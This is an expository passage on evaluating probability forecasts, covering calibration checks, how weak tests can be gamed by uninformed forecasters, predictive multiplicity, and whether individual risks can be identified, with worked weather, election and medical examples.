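A wide bin can hide miscalibration because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a forecaster gave a 62% chance of rain on 40 occasions, of which 18 were wet, and a 78% chance on another 40, of which 38 were wet. In a single bin from 60% to 80%, the average forecast is 70% and 56 of the 80 occasions were wet, also 70%, so the calibration looks perfect. In separate bins, the frequencies are 45% and 95%, both more than two standard deviations from the forecasts, and the forecaster is underconfident.

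Even a small change in the number of bins can alter a reliability diagram. Dimitriadis and colleagues examined rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, on 86 days between July and September 2016. For one forecasting method, using 9, 10 or 11 equal bins produced drastically different diagrams. The ten-bin diagram had a sharp spike near 25% that was probably an artifact of having few forecasts there.

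Researchers often summarize a diagram by its calibration error, the average gap between forecast and frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. Chance makes this number too large. In a bin of n independent events that all have probability p, even a perfect forecaster's expected squared gap is

E(g − p)² = p(1 − p)/n,

where g is the observed frequency. Gaps in either direction count as errors, so they can't cancel between bins. For the bin of 40 forecasts at 70%, the typical chance gap is about 6 points. A perfect forecaster with 400 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins would have an average gap of about 5 points, and with 100 bins it would be about 16. A forecaster with a short record will therefore tend to look worse calibrated than an equally good one with a long record.

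One correction is to subtract an estimate of the error due to chance, as the adjusted Brier score does. Another is to simulate outcomes from the forecasts many times and see how large an error a calibrated forecaster would usually show.

### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues use isotonic regression to avoid choosing bins arbitrarily. They assume only that events with higher forecasts happen at least as often as events with lower ones. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm merges neighboring groups wherever their observed frequencies violate this assumption.

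For example, suppose it rained on 3 of 10 days with a forecast of 20%, 2 of 10 days with a forecast of 30%, and 5 of 10 days with a forecast of 40%. The frequency of rain falls from 30% to 20% as the forecast rises from 20% to 30%, so the algorithm merges those two groups into one with 5 wet days out of 20, or 25%. The 40% forecasts have a higher frequency, 50%, so the merging stops. Two analysts who use this algorithm on the same data will always get the same diagram.

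In simulations, this method estimated the true frequencies more accurately than several binning schemes at every sample size. The monotone assumption is reasonable for most forecasters, but the method will smooth out a real reversal, such as when a forecaster's 80% forecasts come true less often than their 70% forecasts.

The method also splits a Brier score much as Murphy's decomposition does. The miscalibration term is the improvement in the score from replacing each forecast with its isotonic frequency. For the forecasts in Niamey, a constant forecast equal to the observed frequency of rain would have scored 0.244.

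| Forecast method | Brier score | Miscalibration | Score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Centre ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.200 |
| Climate averages | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.212 |
| Statistically corrected ensemble | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.214 |
| Statistical model of past data | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.189 |

The European Centre's ensemble, which combines 52 runs of a world-leading weather model, scored worse than the constant forecast. After recalibration it would have been the second best of the four, so it evidently contained useful information but its stated probabilities were poorly calibrated. The recalibrated scores benefit from hindsight, because the algorithm fitted the frequencies to the same 86 days that were scored. Isotonic regression fixes the instability of the bins, but chance still inflates the miscalibration term because it can never be negative.

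The intervals also require the events to be independent, or at least exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A later paper with the same main title, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), shows isotonic diagrams with confidence bands that are valid for any sample size and any distribution of forecasts.

Another recent approach fits a smooth curve to the outcomes and draws a "calibration belt" around it. If the diagonal leaves the belt, the evaluator can see where the forecasts fail and in which direction. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) describes a model that passed on its development sample but failed on an outside sample, where its low predictions were too low and those above 42% were too high, the usual signs of overconfidence.

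*Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026) observes that bands narrow as data accumulate, which makes violations easier to detect. As with Spiegelhalter's test, almost any real forecaster will eventually fail, so an evaluator has to decide how much miscalibration is acceptable. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) treats this decision as a separate step in designing a test, along with choosing the type of prediction, the measure of agreement and the decision procedure. For example, an engineer may care only about dangerous overconfidence.

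Suppose an error of up to five points is tolerable. To establish that 70% forecasts meet this standard, the evaluator needs a confidence interval entirely between 65% and 75%. That takes at least 320 forecasts in the bin, even if exactly 70% of the events happen. The interval from the bin of 40, 45% to 75%, is consistent with a tolerable error but also with an error as large as 25 points.

### One national swing in 2010

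After the 2010 US midterm elections, Gelman checked Nate Silver's forecasts for all 435 House seats. Sam Wang, a biologist who also forecast elections, had claimed that Silver's forecasts overstated the uncertainty.

| Forecast chance of a Republican win | Races | Share Republicans won |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 165 | 1% |
| 10–20% | 11 | 27% |
| 20–30% | 5 | 20% |
| 30–40% | 11 | 27% |
| 40–50% | 6 | 50% |
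| 50–60% | 12 | 67% |
| 60–70% | 10 | 90% |
| 70–80% | 10 | 100% |
| 80–90% | 19 | 100% |
| 90–100% | 186 | 100% |

Republicans won 38 of the 39 races in which Silver gave them a 60% to 90% chance. The midpoints of the probability bins give an expected total of about 30 wins. If the races had been independent, the probability of at least 38 wins would have been about 1 in 2,200, and Wang's claim would look well supported.

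But the races were not independent. Gelman pointed out that the results are close to calibrated if the forecast of the national swing was off by 3 percentage points.

Suppose a forecaster expects Republicans to lead by 2.6 points in each of many districts. The forecaster's error has a national part with a standard deviation of 3 points and a local part with a standard deviation of 4, which combine to give a standard deviation of 5. The Republican therefore has a 70% chance in each district. If the nation swings 3 points further towards the Republicans than expected, they will win about 92% of these districts. If it swings 3 points the other way, they will win about 46%. The observed frequency will be far from 70% in both cases, even though the 70% forecasts were correct.

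A swing doesn't fully explain the 2010 table, though. Republicans should then have beaten expectations in the lower bins too, but they won 7 of the 27 races with forecasts between 10% and 40%, almost exactly as many as expected. A reader who had built a rival model argued that Silver had counted some of the uncertainty twice, once nationally and once in each district. Silver may therefore have been somewhat underconfident and also missed the swing. HuffPost's forecasts had a similar excess, with Republicans winning 41 of 43 races when about 34 wins were expected. This could have happened because both outlets missed the same swing or because both were too cautious.

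One election can't separate these explanations because it contains only one national swing. As with comparisons of state forecasts, the evaluator needs more election nights, not more districts. Gelman also noted an awkward consequence for honest forecasters. Anyone who allows properly for rare national surprises will look underconfident in most years, when no such surprise occurs. (The post has "overconfident" here, an apparent slip.)

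Another reader cited the Bank of England. A 2005 review found the Bank's inflation and growth forecasts underconfident, but by the reader's account, inflation in 2008 reached a level that the 2007 forecasts had given a 1 in 300,000 chance.

### Calibrated but uninformative

Suppose it rains every other day. The table compares three forecasters. The first two come from an example by Foster and Hart (2023), and the third comes from Foster and Vohra.

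| Forecast on wet days | Forecast on dry days | Squared calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

It rains on half the days, so the forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated. The forecasts of 90% and 10% are miscalibrated, but they are more useful to anyone planning a picnic and get a better Brier score. Any forecaster can pass a calibration check by always forecasting the base rate, which is the overall share of wet days.

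An evaluator can catch this by checking calibration on selected days. Looking only at even-numbered days would expose the constant 50% forecast, since it rains on all of them or none. But if two wet days always alternate with two dry ones, it rains on half the even days and half the odd days, so this check finds nothing. The evaluator would have to look at days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. However many selections an evaluator tries, they may all miss some pattern, which is why estimates of grouping loss are only lower bounds.

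### Why coherent forecasters expect to pass

Forecasters are coherent if their probabilities obey the laws of probability. Nobody can then sell them a set of bets that each seem fair to them but together are certain to lose money. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being calibrated in the long run.

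The theorem covers any selection of days, provided the evaluator decides whether to include each day before seeing its weather. If the selection includes infinitely many days, the forecaster assigns probability 1 to the gap between the average forecast and the share of wet days shrinking to zero. This follows from a version of the law of large numbers, because under the forecaster's own probabilities the surprise y − q has expected value zero each day, whatever happened before.

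The proof does not require the forecaster's probabilities to match the weather. A coherent forecaster who knows little about the weather will expect to be calibrated just as confidently as a coherent expert, so this confidence is not evidence of skill.

Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that they think Denver's maximum has an even chance of exceeding, and the maximum exceeds it on 80% of days. Dawid concluded that a coherent forecaster has to dismiss this record as bad luck, however long it gets. They may learn from the weather, but only in ways that their original probabilities already allowed for. Someone who notices that their 30% forecasts come true 20% of the time, and starts saying 20% instead, is incoherent by this standard. The adjustment seems sensible, and Dawid saw the conflict as a problem for the theory of coherence, because no realistic forecaster is certain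 of their own calibration.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that without feedback on earlier outcomes, coherent forecasters expect to be calibrated only under further conditions.

Dawid also showed how easily a forecaster with the wrong model can pass a calibration check. After r wet days out of n, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next day a probability of rain of (r + 1)/(n + 2). If the share of wet days approaches a limit, the forecasts approach the same limit and are calibrated, even if wet days cluster and the forecaster has assumed they don't. Checking calibration separately on the days that follow rain would reveal the mistake.

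### Passing without knowing anything

Some tests are so weak that a forecaster can pass them with a simple trick. In *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) consider a test that compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. A forecaster can pass it by saying 50% on the first day, then 100% whenever the average forecast so far has been too low and 0% whenever it has been too high. After the first day, this amounts to predicting with certainty that each day will be like the one before. The sum of the forecasts always differs from the number of rainy days by exactly half a day, so after 100 days the average forecast is off by 0.5 percentage points, whatever the weather.

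The AUC, a popular measure, can also be gamed. It is the chance that a randomly chosen event had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event. Byrne (2015), in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, shows that someone forecasting rain one day at a time can always get a perfect score. They only have to place each new forecast above those for all earlier dry days and below those for all earlier wet days. Every wet day then has a higher forecast than every dry day. For example, they can say 50% on the first day, 25% on the second if the first was wet, and 37.5% on the third if the second was dry.

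A full calibration check is harder to beat. No forecaster who follows a fixed rule can be calibrated on every possible sequence of weather. Any such rule fails on the sequence in which it rains whenever the rule gives a chance of 50% or less and stays dry whenever the rule gives more. It then rains every time after a forecast of 30% and never after a forecast of 80%, and the frequency of rain differs from every forecast by at least 50 percentage points. The weather doesn't have to react to the forecasts for this to happen, because anyone who knew the rule could write out the whole sequence beforehand.

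Oakes (1985) used a similar construction in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* to settle a question Dawid had left open. In this construction, the chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it, so even a coherent forecaster, who is certain of being calibrated, will be miscalibrated.

The result changes if the forecaster chooses each forecast partly at random. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that such a forecaster can be almost certain of long-run calibration on every sequence, without knowing anything about the weather. This holds even if an opponent controls the weather and knows the forecaster's procedure and all the past forecasts, as long as the opponent fixes each day's weather before seeing that day's random choice. The paper appeared seven years after its first version. Several journals had rejected it without review because the result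 "cannot be true", according to Hart (2022) in *Calibrated Forecasts*.

Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker" who tries to make the calibration error as large as possible:

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, including any randomness in it. They could then calculate the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest 10%.
2. Days with a forecast of 70% would have true chances between 65% and 75%. Over enough such days, the frequency of rain would be within about 5 points of the average chance, and so between 60% and 80%. The same holds for every other forecast, so the calibration error would be at most about 10 points.
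3. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy the rainmaker could use.
4. John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to games with finitely many moves in which players may randomize. It guarantees that if a good reply to every strategy exists, there is also a single randomized strategy that does equally well against all of them.

The last step isn't valid in general, because having a method that works for each case doesn't imply that a single method works for all of them. It is valid here because the forecaster can randomize.

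Hart also calculates how long this takes. With N evenly spaced forecasts, rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the error, and chance adds at most ½√(N/T) after T days. When T reaches N³, their sum is at most 1/N. An ignorant forecaster can therefore guarantee an expected error of at most 10 percentage points after 1,000 days, but guaranteeing one point by this method takes a million days. The proof shows only that such a strategy exists, but other researchers have constructed explicit ones.

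### Almost any single-forecaster test has the same weakness

A stricter test doesn't solve this problem if it still reliably passes forecasters who report the true probabilities. In *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, Sandroni (2003) proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass any such test too. If the test passes a true expert with a probability of at least 95%, the ignorant forecaster can also pass with a probability of at least 95%, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

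The theorem has several conditions:

- The evaluator judges one forecaster, using only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made.
- The test reaches a verdict after a finite number of events.
- It passes a true expert with high probability whatever process generates the events.
- The forecaster knows the test and may randomize.

The argument resembles Hart's, except that the forecaster wins this game by passing the test. If the forecaster knew how the opponent was choosing the outcomes, they could report the true probabilities and would pass at least 95% of the time. By a minimax theorem, there is then a single randomized strategy that does as well on every sequence. Foster and Vohra explain that this works because a lottery over several probability distributions is itself a probability distribution. Any random plan for choosing outcomes that could defeat ignorant forecasters is therefore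 also a forecast that an expert could make, and the test must pass the expert.

Waiting longer doesn't help. Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests that may run forever before passing anyone, as long as the tests use only forecasts already made. Such tests include calibration checks on many selected sets of days and tests based on likelihoods. Shmaya extended the result further, to essentially every test of forecasts and outcomes that mathematicians can describe explicitly.

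Fining forecasters who fail such a test doesn't help either. If a contract with these fines is still attractive to a true expert, it will also be attractive to an ignorant forecaster, even one who judges it by the worst possible case.

Keeping the test secret offers some protection. If the evaluator picks one of several tests at random and the forecaster knows the odds, the mixture acts as a single known test, and the theorem still applies. But Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single strategy can pass all such tests, so a forecaster who knows neither the test nor the odds can't be sure of passing.

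The theorem concerns someone who sets out to pass a known test. A pass is therefore weakest as evidence when the forecaster has a strong incentive to pass and has studied the criteria. The theorem does not imply that weather services or election forecasters are cheating, or that failing a calibration check is meaningless.

### Ways around the theorem

An evaluator can catch an ignorant forecaster by demanding a complete theory at the start, with a probability for every day after every possible history. The evaluator can then use what the forecaster would have said in circumstances that never arose. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg (2006) built such a test under a disputed assumption of set theory, which Olszewski and Sandroni later removed. Roughly, the test assigns each theory its own small set of outcome sequences, to which that theory gives probability 1 and almost every other theory gives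 probability 0. The forecaster fails if the actual sequence falls outside the set. A complete theory is therefore more testable than a stream of daily forecasts, but the test is hardly practical. Foster and Vohra note that, in versions that can fail a forecaster in finite time, exposing an ignorant one may take extremely long.

The evaluator can also rule out some processes in advance. Nabil Al-Najjar and colleagues (2009) allow only processes that a forecaster could learn from data well enough to predict far into the future. The forecaster must name a date by which they will have learned enough to make sharp predictions about later frequencies. An informed forecaster passes this test and an uninformed one can't. However, the evaluator must already know something about the process, and will wrongly fail an expert if they are wrong about it.

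Another reply is that the ignorant strategy may be impossible to compute. Even with ten days and eleven permitted forecasts, there are 11 to the power of 1,023 fixed rules, because a rule needs a forecast for each of 1,023 possible histories. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra (2009) designed a quick test in which the sequence of outcomes encodes a large number followed by its factors. A forecaster fails if they gave little probability to a correct factorization that then appears. To pass without inside knowledge, they would have to factor large numbers efficiently, which most computer scientists consider infeasible on ordinary computers. This reply applies only to specially designed tests, since efficient methods for passing the ordinary calibration check already exist.

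Comparing forecasters is the most practical response. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart (2008) proposed *cross-calibration*, which checks each forecaster's calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. Suppose A gives a 50% chance of rain every day, while B correctly says 80% on half the days and 20% on the rest. A passes an ordinary check. But on the days when B says 80%, it rains 80% of the time while A still says 50%, so A fails the joint check and B passes. A can't prepare for the joint check without knowing what B will say.

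Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) showed that a simple test, which Foster and Vohra interpret as a likelihood ratio, can tell an informed forecaster from an uninformed competitor within a fixed time. In the example, the ratio in B's favor typically reaches 20 to 1 after about 16 days. An uninformed forecaster has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching that ratio against someone who reports the true probabilities. If the uninformed forecaster's predictions are almost identical to the expert's, the test can't tell the two apart, but then it matters little which one a client follows.

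These guarantees hold only if at least one forecaster is informed. Olszewski and Sandroni proved in 2009 that when nobody is, several ignorant forecasters can independently pass a comparative test designed to find someone who knows the truth. A forecaster who knows a rival's method in advance has a similar advantage, because the rival's forecasts are then part of a known test.

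## Judging the probability given to an individual case

Calibration checks and score comparisons pool many events. But a patient who hears that her cancer has a 60% chance of returning wants to know about her own case, and she will see only one outcome.

### Two calibrated answers for one patient

Suppose doctors A and B forecast which of 600 patients will relapse within a year. A knows only each patient's age, and B knows only the result of each patient's scan. From long experience, A knows how often patients of each age relapse, and B knows how often patients with each scan result relapse. This year's patients follow the usual pattern.

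| Patients | Number | Relapses | Relapse rate | A's forecast | B's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, clear scan | 100 | 10 | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Under 50, suspicious scan | 100 | 30 | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| 50 or over, clear scan | 200 | 50 | 25% | 50% | 20% |
| 50 or over, suspicious scan | 200 | 150 | 75% | 50% | 60% |

Both doctors are perfectly calibrated. Doctor A gave 200 patients a 20% chance of relapse, and 40 of them relapsed, while Doctor B gave 300 patients a 60% chance, and 180 relapsed. Yet A gives Nora, who is under 50 and has a suspicious scan, a 20% chance, and B gives her 60%.

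B has the better average Brier score, 0.20 against A's 0.22, so a hospital that could keep only one of them should keep B. But B's lead comes entirely from the older patients. Among the 100 patients like Nora, 30% relapsed. A's forecast was closer to that rate, and A scored 0.22 on them against B's 0.30. Nora's own outcome won't settle which forecast was better for her, because a relapse would favor B's by only 3 to 1, and a year without one would favor A's by only 2 to 1.

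A doctor who knew both facts would give Nora 30% and score 0.175 overall. Even that 30% is an average over people who share both facts, and a genetic test might separate them into higher and lower risks. Imrey and Dawid (2015) define a group's risk as the average of its members' individual risks in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, and point out that the members' outcomes can't fully determine those individual risks.

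### The reference class problem

Nora belongs to many groups with different relapse rates, and the data don't show which group's rate to use as her probability. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) uses the example of the actress Angelina Jolie, who wrote in 2013 that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure seems to come from a genetic testing company's website, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. Dawid asks whether it was right for Jolie or her doctors to treat a figure about a group as her own risk.

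Analysts usually estimate one man's chance of dying within a year from the death rate among people who match him on a few characteristics, such as age and smoking. This ignores everything else they know about him. If they matched on more and more facts, the rate might approach a stable value. Dawid calls that hypothetical limit "deep" risk, but sees little evidence that it exists. Evidence would be hard to collect, because each added fact leaves fewer matching people, until only the man himself remains.

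Having plenty of data doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose Karl fails 10% of his exams, but 40% of students fail statistics. Someone who knew only Karl's record could reasonably give him a 10% chance of failing statistics, and someone who knew only the exam's record could reasonably say 40%. A forecaster with both records should consider both Karl's ability and the exam's difficulty, but the two failure rates don't show how to combine them.

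Dawid also tries the opposite approach, starting with individual forecasts and asking what they imply about groups. He requires the forecasts to be calibrated on every set of cases that someone could select using the information the forecaster had, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. He had proved earlier that if two forecasters with the same information both meet this standard, the difference between their forecasts shrinks to zero as cases accumulate.

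This nearly determines the probabilities, but not for any particular person, because changing the forecasts for even a million people would not affect calibration in an endless sequence. The probabilities also depend on the forecaster's information. A better-informed forecaster's probabilities will scatter around a less informed one's, as the rates of 10% and 30% do around A's forecast of 20%.

Dawid concludes that people should not judge his forecasts by how well they estimate objective individual risks, because nobody can observe such risks and, in his view, they do not exist. He would accept tests of his forecasts against outcomes in suitable groups. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) similarly treats probabilities as the output of prediction methods that people can validate only on sets of predictions.

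For parole decisions, Dawid suggests basing forecasts on only a few characteristics, which a statute could specify. Although the forecasts would be less sharp, there would be enough similar prisoners to check them. But a prisoner with unusual circumstances would have to appeal and show that the list left out something relevant.

### Why more data may not narrow the range

A bank might hope to give each loan applicant a range for p, the probability of default given the applicant's *features* (recorded facts such as age and income). The range might be 18% to 22%, and the bank would want it to narrow as its records grow. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, asked whether any method can produce such ranges without assumptions about how p depends on the features. Barber required only that the ranges contain p for a chosen share of new applicants,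 say 90%, whatever process produced the data.

The answer is no if the features are so detailed that no exact combination ever occurs twice, unless p is usually close to 0 or 1. As with the two worlds with identical weather records, the bank can't distinguish a world in which every applicant has a 50% chance of default from one in which a coin toss has assigned each combination of features a chance of either 0 or 100%. In the second world, a valid method has to include the correct extreme, 0 or 100%, for 90% of applicants. Because the two worlds can't be distinguished, the method must include the extremes just as often in the first world, where the true chance is always 50%.

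Barber also calculated how short the ranges can be on average. If everyone has the same probability p, no more than one half, and the method may miss a share a of applicants, also below one half, the minimum average length is

- 1 − a/(2p) when a is less than p
- p/(2a) when a is at least p.

With 90% coverage, the minimum average width of the range is 90 percentage points if p is 50%, 75 points if p is 20% and 25 points if p is 5%. This minimum does not depend on the number of records. When p is 50%, one method that achieves it reports "0 to 100%" for nine applicants in ten and an empty range for the tenth.

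The bank's model may still be giving every applicant exactly the right probability, but the bank can't prove this from the outcomes without further assumptions.

Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, worked out how often combinations of features must repeat for the ranges to shrink towards zero. If there are M equally common combinations, n records contain about n²/(2M) matching pairs. The ranges can shrink towards zero when M is much smaller than n², and their shortest possible length is then roughly proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). They can't when M is much larger than n², because there are almost no matching pairs.

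If there are a million combinations, the bank should expect about 50 matching pairs in 10,000 records, and the expression equals 0.32. With a million records, it should expect about 500,000 pairs, and the expression falls to 0.03. The pairs allow an unbiased estimate of the model's squared error, much as event groups do for the adjusted Brier score. The bank can then put a range around the model's forecasts, even for combinations it has never seen. But the guarantee still covers 90% of applicants on average, and the bank can't tell from it which applicants make up the other 10%.

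The bank could get more matches, and so narrow its range, by rounding incomes to the nearest $10,000. But p would then be the probability given the rounded facts, which define a broader reference class.

### Models that score alike but disagree about people

One person's forecast hardly affects an average score. If a bank raises the probability for one of the 10,000 applicants in a test set from 20% to 60%, the Brier score changes by less than 0.00005. Models with nearly equal scores can therefore give the same person very different probabilities, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) describes it as unavoidable when the class of permitted models is flexible enough.

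Marx, Du Pin Calmon and Ustun measured the problem in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) for yes-or-no predictions of whether defendants would be arrested again. Two models' probabilities can conflict even when their yes-or-no predictions agree. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an artificial example with 400 cases in which two models make identical yes-or-no predictions, but one gives a case a probability of 9.3% and the other gives the same case 40.0%.

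The conflict can be entirely arbitrary. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that some patients' diagnostic predictions depended on the random seed, the number used to generate the random choices in training. The models disagreed mostly about particular patients, and they agreed more about those they usually classified correctly. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cautions that even many equally good models may mostly agree, so the problem can be far less severe than worst-case calculations suggest.

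Wide disagreement also shows that the models could be better. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, use an identity for squared error:

score of the averaged forecasts = average of the two scores − D/4,

where D is the average squared gap between the two models' forecasts. For doctors A and B, D is 0.06. Averaging their forecasts would therefore score 0.21 − 0.015 = 0.195, better than either doctor alone. If two models have the same score and disagree at all, their average beats both.

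Eaton and colleagues use the identity in reverse to show that if combining two models would barely improve the score, their forecasts must already be close. Stacking, a common technique, trains k models and finds their best weighted combination. For two stacks trained independently, the expected D is at most four times the improvement from doubling k. If doubling k would lower the squared error by only 0.001, the expected D is at most 0.004, which means a typical gap of about 6 percentage points. A small gap means that an applicant's forecast depends less on chance, but the forecast isn't necessarily more accurate, because both stacks may be missing the same useful information.

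### Passing stated tests instead of being correct

Since nobody can check whether a forecast equals p, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, propose a different standard. Use the model to simulate an outcome for each person, so that someone with a 20% forecast relapses in the simulation with probability 20%. The model meets the standard if no test from a stated collection can tell the simulated outcomes from the real ones. In symbols, every test T must satisfy

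|P(T flags a real case) − P(T flags a simulated case)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance chosen in advance.

For example, a test might flag patients under 50 who had a suspicious scan and relapsed. It flags 30 of the 600 real cases, or 5%. It would flag an average of 3.3% of the cases simulated from A's forecasts and 10% of those simulated from B's. With a tolerance of one percentage point, both doctors fail. If every test in the collection used only age and outcome, A would pass.

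Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of test by what the tester may see, using the example of a medical board that audits a program for predicting survival:

1. With no access, the board sees patients' files and outcomes, but no forecasts.
2. With sample access, it also sees the forecast for each of those patients.
3. With oracle access, it can ask the program for a forecast for any patient, including patients outside the sample.
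4. With code access, it can read the program itself.

No-access tests essentially check that the average forecast is right in each group that the tests can pick out. Sample-access tests check calibration within each of those groups, which is called *multicalibration*. One can always build a model that passes at these two levels, and its size grows only in proportion to the size of the tests and to 1/ε², however complicated the real process is. At the oracle and code levels, the models built to pass can be much larger. Dwork and colleagues prove, under plausible assumptions about what computers can do efficiently, that some of this extra complexity is unavoidable. They see this as a scientific reason to let auditors query a risk program instead of giving them only its past predictions.

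A model can pass every feasible test and still be far from p. Suppose half of all patients are certain to relapse and the rest are certain not to. Their files determine who will relapse, but there is no feasible way to compute it. A forecast of 50% for everyone would pass all of these tests. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, apply the same idea to ordinary calibration. They treat different measures of calibration error as different ways of distinguishing real outcomes from outcomes simulated using the model's probabilities.

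### Reconciling two models

Two people with conflicting models can use the conflict itself to improve them, provided they agree on the data. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, give a procedure called Reconcile:

1. Choose a gap ε that counts as a substantial disagreement, and a share α of cases that is small enough to ignore.
2. Find the cases where the forecasts differ by more than ε. Separate those where A's forecast is higher from those where B's is higher.
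3. In each of these groups, compare both models' average forecasts with the observed rate.
4. Find the error with the largest value of (group's share of all cases) × (gap from the observed rate)². Shift that model's forecasts throughout the group by the size of the gap.
5. Repeat until the models disagree substantially on less than a share α of cases.

With ε set at 20 percentage points and α at 5%, doctors A and B disagree substantially about older patients with clear scans, where A gives higher probabilities, and about younger patients with suspicious scans, where B does.

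| Round | Group | Relapse rate | A | B | Correction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 or over, clear scan | 25% | 50% | 20% | A moves to 25% | A: 0.220 to 0.199 |
| 2 | Under 50, suspicious scan | 30% | 20% | 60% | B moves to 30% | B: 0.200 to 0.185 |

After two rounds, the forecasts differ by at most 10 points for every patient, so the procedure stops.

Each correction improves the score by a predictable amount. If Δ is the observed rate minus the model's average forecast in the group, adding Δ to a forecast q lowers its Brier score by

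(q − y)² − (q + Δ − y)² = 2Δ(y − q) − Δ².

Within the group, y − q averages Δ, so the average improvement is 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ². Averaged over all cases, the improvement is Δ² times the group's share. In the first round, this is 0.25² × 1/3 ≈ 0.021. We can make the correction using only the group's rate, without knowing anyone's individual probability.

The process has to end because the scores can't fall below zero. While a share α or more of the cases is in dispute, one of the two groups contains at least α/2 of all cases. The models' average forecasts there are more than ε apart, so at least one of them is more than ε/2 from the observed rate. Correcting the largest error therefore improves a score by at least

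(α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8.

The full procedure rounds its corrections slightly, which reduces this guarantee to αε²/16. For the two doctors, the upper bound is then 0.42/0.000125 = 3,360 rounds, far more than the two they needed.

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues found the same on real data in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025). They ran Reconcile 4,517 times on pairs of models trained on five standard data sets, including records of criminal defendants and loan applicants. Every run finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limit averaged about 2,800. Scores improved, and substantial disagreement almost always fell to zero. The paired models weren't always closely matched at the start, because the researchers treated scores up to 0.05 apart as comparable.

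Reconcile needs data that neither model saw in training, because otherwise it might correct a model to fit noise. The number of cases it needs is roughly proportional to 1/(α³ε²) and does not depend on how complicated the models are. The sample also has to represent the people the forecasts are meant for.

### What agreement does not prove

Roth and colleagues state the limit of Reconcile in a heading, "Agreement is Guaranteed; Not Truth." After reconciliation, A gives older patients with suspicious scans a 50% chance of relapse and B gives them 60%, but 75% of them relapsed. Reconcile did not correct this error because the two forecasts were within 20 points of each other. A smaller ε would have exposed it. But no choice of ε would expose the error for younger patients with clear scans, because A and B both give them exactly 20%, and only 10% relapsed.

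A third model that disagreed with both doctors about those patients could restart the process. A patient's final probability can therefore depend on which models were available and the order in which someone reconciled them. When Behzad and colleagues reconciled a series of models on income data, one order produced a final squared error of 0.155 and another 0.146. On the one data set with a continuous outcome, simple averaging had a lower squared error than reconciling the models in sequence.

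Roth and colleagues also consider Kasey, who is among the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. The models' agreement about the other 99% doesn't help him. They reply that, because such cases are rare, an institution can send them to a panel of experts or use whichever forecast is more favorable to the person. This is a sensible way to handle the decision, but it doesn't settle what Kasey's probability is. Roth and Tolbert (2025) state in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem across many predictions but can't solve it for one person.

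### What would identify p

The most direct evidence is repeated outcomes for the same case. The photographs are an example, because about 50 people labeled each one, giving it its own observed frequency of "cat" labels. With 50 labels, the standard error of that frequency can be as high as 7 percentage points, and a 95% margin of error of 3 points can require more than 1,000 labels. The frequency estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person would call the picture a cat, which is different from the chance that the picture shows a cat.

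Repeating a case shows its probability only if earlier outcomes don't change later ones. Dawid imagines that Karl can retake his statistics exam without limit, but that each pass raises his confidence and each failure lowers it. He models this with an urn that starts with one red ball, for a pass, and one green ball, for a failure. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same color. The share of red draws will settle in the long run, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. Even if Karl passed 90% of a thousand attempts, his chance of passing the first would have been 50%.

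If we know the mechanism that produces an outcome, we can work out p without observing any outcomes. For example, someone who wins unless the card dealt from a well-shuffled pack is a diamond has a 75% chance of winning. The violence-risk researchers Hart, Michie and Cooke nevertheless calculated a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 99% for a single deal, to show how little can be inferred about individuals from group data. Dawid rejects the calculation. The result of one deal is uncertain, but its probability is known, so there is nothing for the interval to estimate. Few cases besides games and deliberate randomization can be handled this way, because nobody has a comparable description of how a patient relapses or a borrower defaults.

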